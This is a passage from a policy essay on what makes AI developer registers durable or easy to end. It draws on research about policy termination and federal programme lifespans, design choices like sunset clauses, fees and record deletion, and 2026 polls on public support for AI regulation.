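In the 1970s, political scientists began to study how governments end policies. A later review, *The evolution of research on organizational termination*, counts Eugene Bardach's 1976 work among the field's theoretical foundations. Bardach distinguished three kinds of people who join forces to end a policy. Some think the policy is wrong, some want the money for other purposes, and some want to clear the way for a better policy. All three appear in the cases above. Canadian rifle owners objected to registration itself, members of Congress cut the livestock scheme's funding, and Sweden's Data Inspection Board wanted to replace case-by-case permission with general rules. An AI register costs the public very little, so people looking for savings are unlikely to try to end it.

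DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long, among them legal obstacles and the coalitions that form to defend a programme. An AI register has few such defenders, because closing it would not take away anyone's pension or local hospital. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, wrote that governments usually justified ending programmes on grounds of cost, inefficiency or ideology, and that ideology seemed to matter most. That fits the revocation of Biden's order on Trump's first day, before anyone had published an evaluation of the survey, but it fits Sweden's Data Act poorly.

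Many schemes are replaced when they end. *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article on policy succession, argues that most terminations lead to a new policy on the same subject. India's import licence, the American livestock register and the EU's data notifications were all replaced in this way. A company that campaigns against a register should therefore consider what might replace it.

#### How long federal programmes survive

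Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied survival on a much larger scale, using data on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They followed each domestic programme after its enactment and distinguished programmes that died from those that Congress restructured or merged. They then compared the party make-up of the Congress that created a programme with that of each later Congress.

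Congress cut, altered and eliminated programmes at high rates, and more often after control had passed from one party to the other. Terminations rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president. According to the political scientist Eric Patashnik's summary of the results for the Niskanen Center, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. If the risk stayed constant, 60 to 66% of programmes would last ten years unchanged.

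Every AI filing duty is still in its first decade, so the estimate is a useful warning, though not a forecast for New York's register. Most of the programmes in the study spend money, and the people who receive it have a reason to defend those programmes. A register pays no one, which probably makes it more vulnerable, but it also costs little, so Congress has less reason to cut it. The study covers federal programmes. A state scheme may be more stable if the state's government rarely changes hands, while a scheme created by executive order is probably less stable.

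The finding about party control applies to AI only to the extent that the parties disagree about AI. Republicans and Democrats clearly disagreed about Biden's order, but they may disagree less in future because most voters in both parties are now concerned about AI.

#### Reforms without a natural constituency

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examined reforms whose politics are closer to those of an AI register. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as serving the general public, with no powerful interest groups behind them and often with powerful interests opposed. Patashnik's six case studies cannot give a survival rate, but they can show why some reforms lasted. According to Kelman's summary, the reforms did best when they changed institutions or the way governments make policy. Kelman was not a neutral reader, because he had led one of the six, the reform of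 federal purchasing in the 1990s.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows the danger. It lowered tax rates for millions of people, but they did not become a strong enough constituency to protect it, as Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010) reports. Timing can matter as well. A Medicare reform of 1988 made elderly people pay premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, they protested and the programme was repealed. (Congress did this the following year.)

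An AI register has the same timing problem, because developers file and pay now to reduce a risk that may lie years ahead. But those paying are a few companies rather than millions of pensioners, so opposition will come mostly through lobbying and lawsuits, and legislators can resist it without losing many votes.

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) recommends asking, before a policy passes, whether it will build or undermine its own support. Sweden's licence undermined its own support because every new office computer could require another application. An AI register might build support if insurers, journalists or other regulators came to depend on its entries, but a confidential register that only one office reads has little chance of doing so.

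### Designing a scheme that can end

How easily a scheme can be stopped depends largely on how it is drafted, and most of all on whether it has its own statute. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing American laws, including those on export controls, might allow a start without a new statute. Biden's order took this route, which is faster but makes it easier for a later president to end the scheme. A statute is harder to pass, but it protects the scheme better and gives companies more certainty.

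Sponsors may also have to weaken a statute to pass it. Scheffler (2024) uses the term "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" for this kind of problem in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Congress and the courts have since repealed or reduced several of the Act's main provisions, some before they took effect. New York's sponsors may have done better, because they accepted lower penalties in return for an office with its own income. But they also agreed to a later start, which gives opponents more time to attack the register before it has produced anything.

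#### Sunset clauses and reviews

Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of an ordinary federal law in the United States usually need a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature to repeal it. With a sunset clause, supporters need the same approval to keep the law, so 41 senators can end it by blocking renewal. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic rifles expired under a sunset clause in 2004, ten years after it began.

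A sunset clause greatly helps opponents, especially well-funded ones, because they only have to delay renewal. It also forces supporters to show that the scheme works. But the effect depends on which provision expires. India's authorisations for importing servers expire at the end of 2026, but the underlying restriction has no end date. If officials let the authorisation system lapse, importers would apparently need an ordinary licence again.

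The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* points out another weakness: Congress often keeps funding programmes after their legal authority has run out. This matters less for a register, because an office with money but no legal authority can keep its staff but cannot require a company to file.

The Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, supports a bill for regular reviews instead. A bipartisan commission would examine selected agencies and recommend whether to continue, reorganise or eliminate them. The duty stays in force during a review, so its supporters are better off than under a sunset clause. Companies have the staff to submit detailed evidence, so they will probably dominate the process unless the reviewers look for other witnesses. Legislators can also ignore the recommendations, though they could reduce that risk by promising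 to vote on each one by a set date.

A short register might work best if the basic duty to file were permanent but any question that officials added later expired after, say, three years unless legislators approved it. That would address critics' fear of gradual growth without giving them an easy way to end the whole scheme.

#### Thresholds and fees

An adjustable threshold helps small developers, but it also lets a hostile official exempt nearly everyone. Legislators can limit that power by setting a range for the threshold, or by requiring that the largest developers remain covered. Such limits make the scheme more durable, but they leave officials less room to correct a bad threshold.

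Fees protect the regulator from a legislature that wants to withhold its funding, and they indirectly help taxpayers. But they also give the regulator a financial reason to keep a register that is no longer useful, and they give each registrant more reason to fight it. Fee funding is fragile when there are few registrants. If five developers shared the cost equally and one left, the other four would each pay 25% more. A reserve fund or a minimum state contribution would reduce that risk.

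#### Published results and rules on deletion

The registers that ended often had little evidence of their benefits. Canada's firearms agency counted the licences it issued but did not show that they saved lives, and FinCEN never measured the benefit of its ownership reports. An AI office could publish how many developers it found had failed to file, how often investigators used the entries and how many hours registrants spent on them. Supporters or critics could cite those figures, depending on whether the register proved useful. Officials who only want to protect their office may prefer to publish nothing. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the federal government's testing framework should continue, because it is secret.

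Even good figures may miss a register's main benefit, because nobody can count the accidents it prevents by deterring reckless developers. The office could at least publish individual cases in which a filing changed an official decision.

A founding law should also settle what happens to the records. If it doesn't, whoever is in power when the scheme ends will decide, which helps opponents who want to make the scheme expensive to restore. Automatic deletion after a few years protects companies and individuals from leaks, but investigators lose old evidence. Legislators could require officials to delete home addresses and identity documents early and move the history of models and their owners to a closed archive. A later government could then restart the register without rebuilding that history.

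### Public pressure for stricter rules

Public pressure can also favour registration. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

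Majority support in a poll does not guarantee a law. A Quinnipiac University poll from late September found that 81% of respondents would put safety before innovation, and that a large majority would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that it was unclear whether people would rank this above or below safety. The day before Quinnipiac published the poll, President Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures instead of new federal rules.

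These views were not simply a reaction to that summer's security incidents. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed people in February and March, 65% already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People in other countries hold similar views. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that a 2024 survey in 11 countries found majorities in every country for an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

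In Verasight's June poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% wanted companies to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems, which is a kind of reporting requirement. 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, which goes well beyond registration. But 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Many people evidently share Howard's suspicion of the industry but not his opposition to controls on models.

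The same poll gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such figures. Verasight interviewed people on 18 and 19 June, within a week of the government's order against Anthropic's models. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. If so many people had no view on the biggest AI dispute of the month, few are likely to have one on a filing requirement. Large majorities also supported British identity cards before the public learned more about the scheme.

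Voters seem more willing to defend state laws against Congress. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June poll in which only 16% would bar states from regulating AI and 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Half of voters would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules, so they might accept the end of New York's register if a federal one replaced it. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, but its result is consistent with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

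People can support rules for AI without trusting the government to enforce them. The Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans, which suggests that some of them distrusted the Trump administration in particular. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar figure, 63%, and says it has been largely consistent since 2023, when Biden was president.

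Politicians can still change course when public opinion and events shift in the same direction. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 he directed state authorities to develop new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models.
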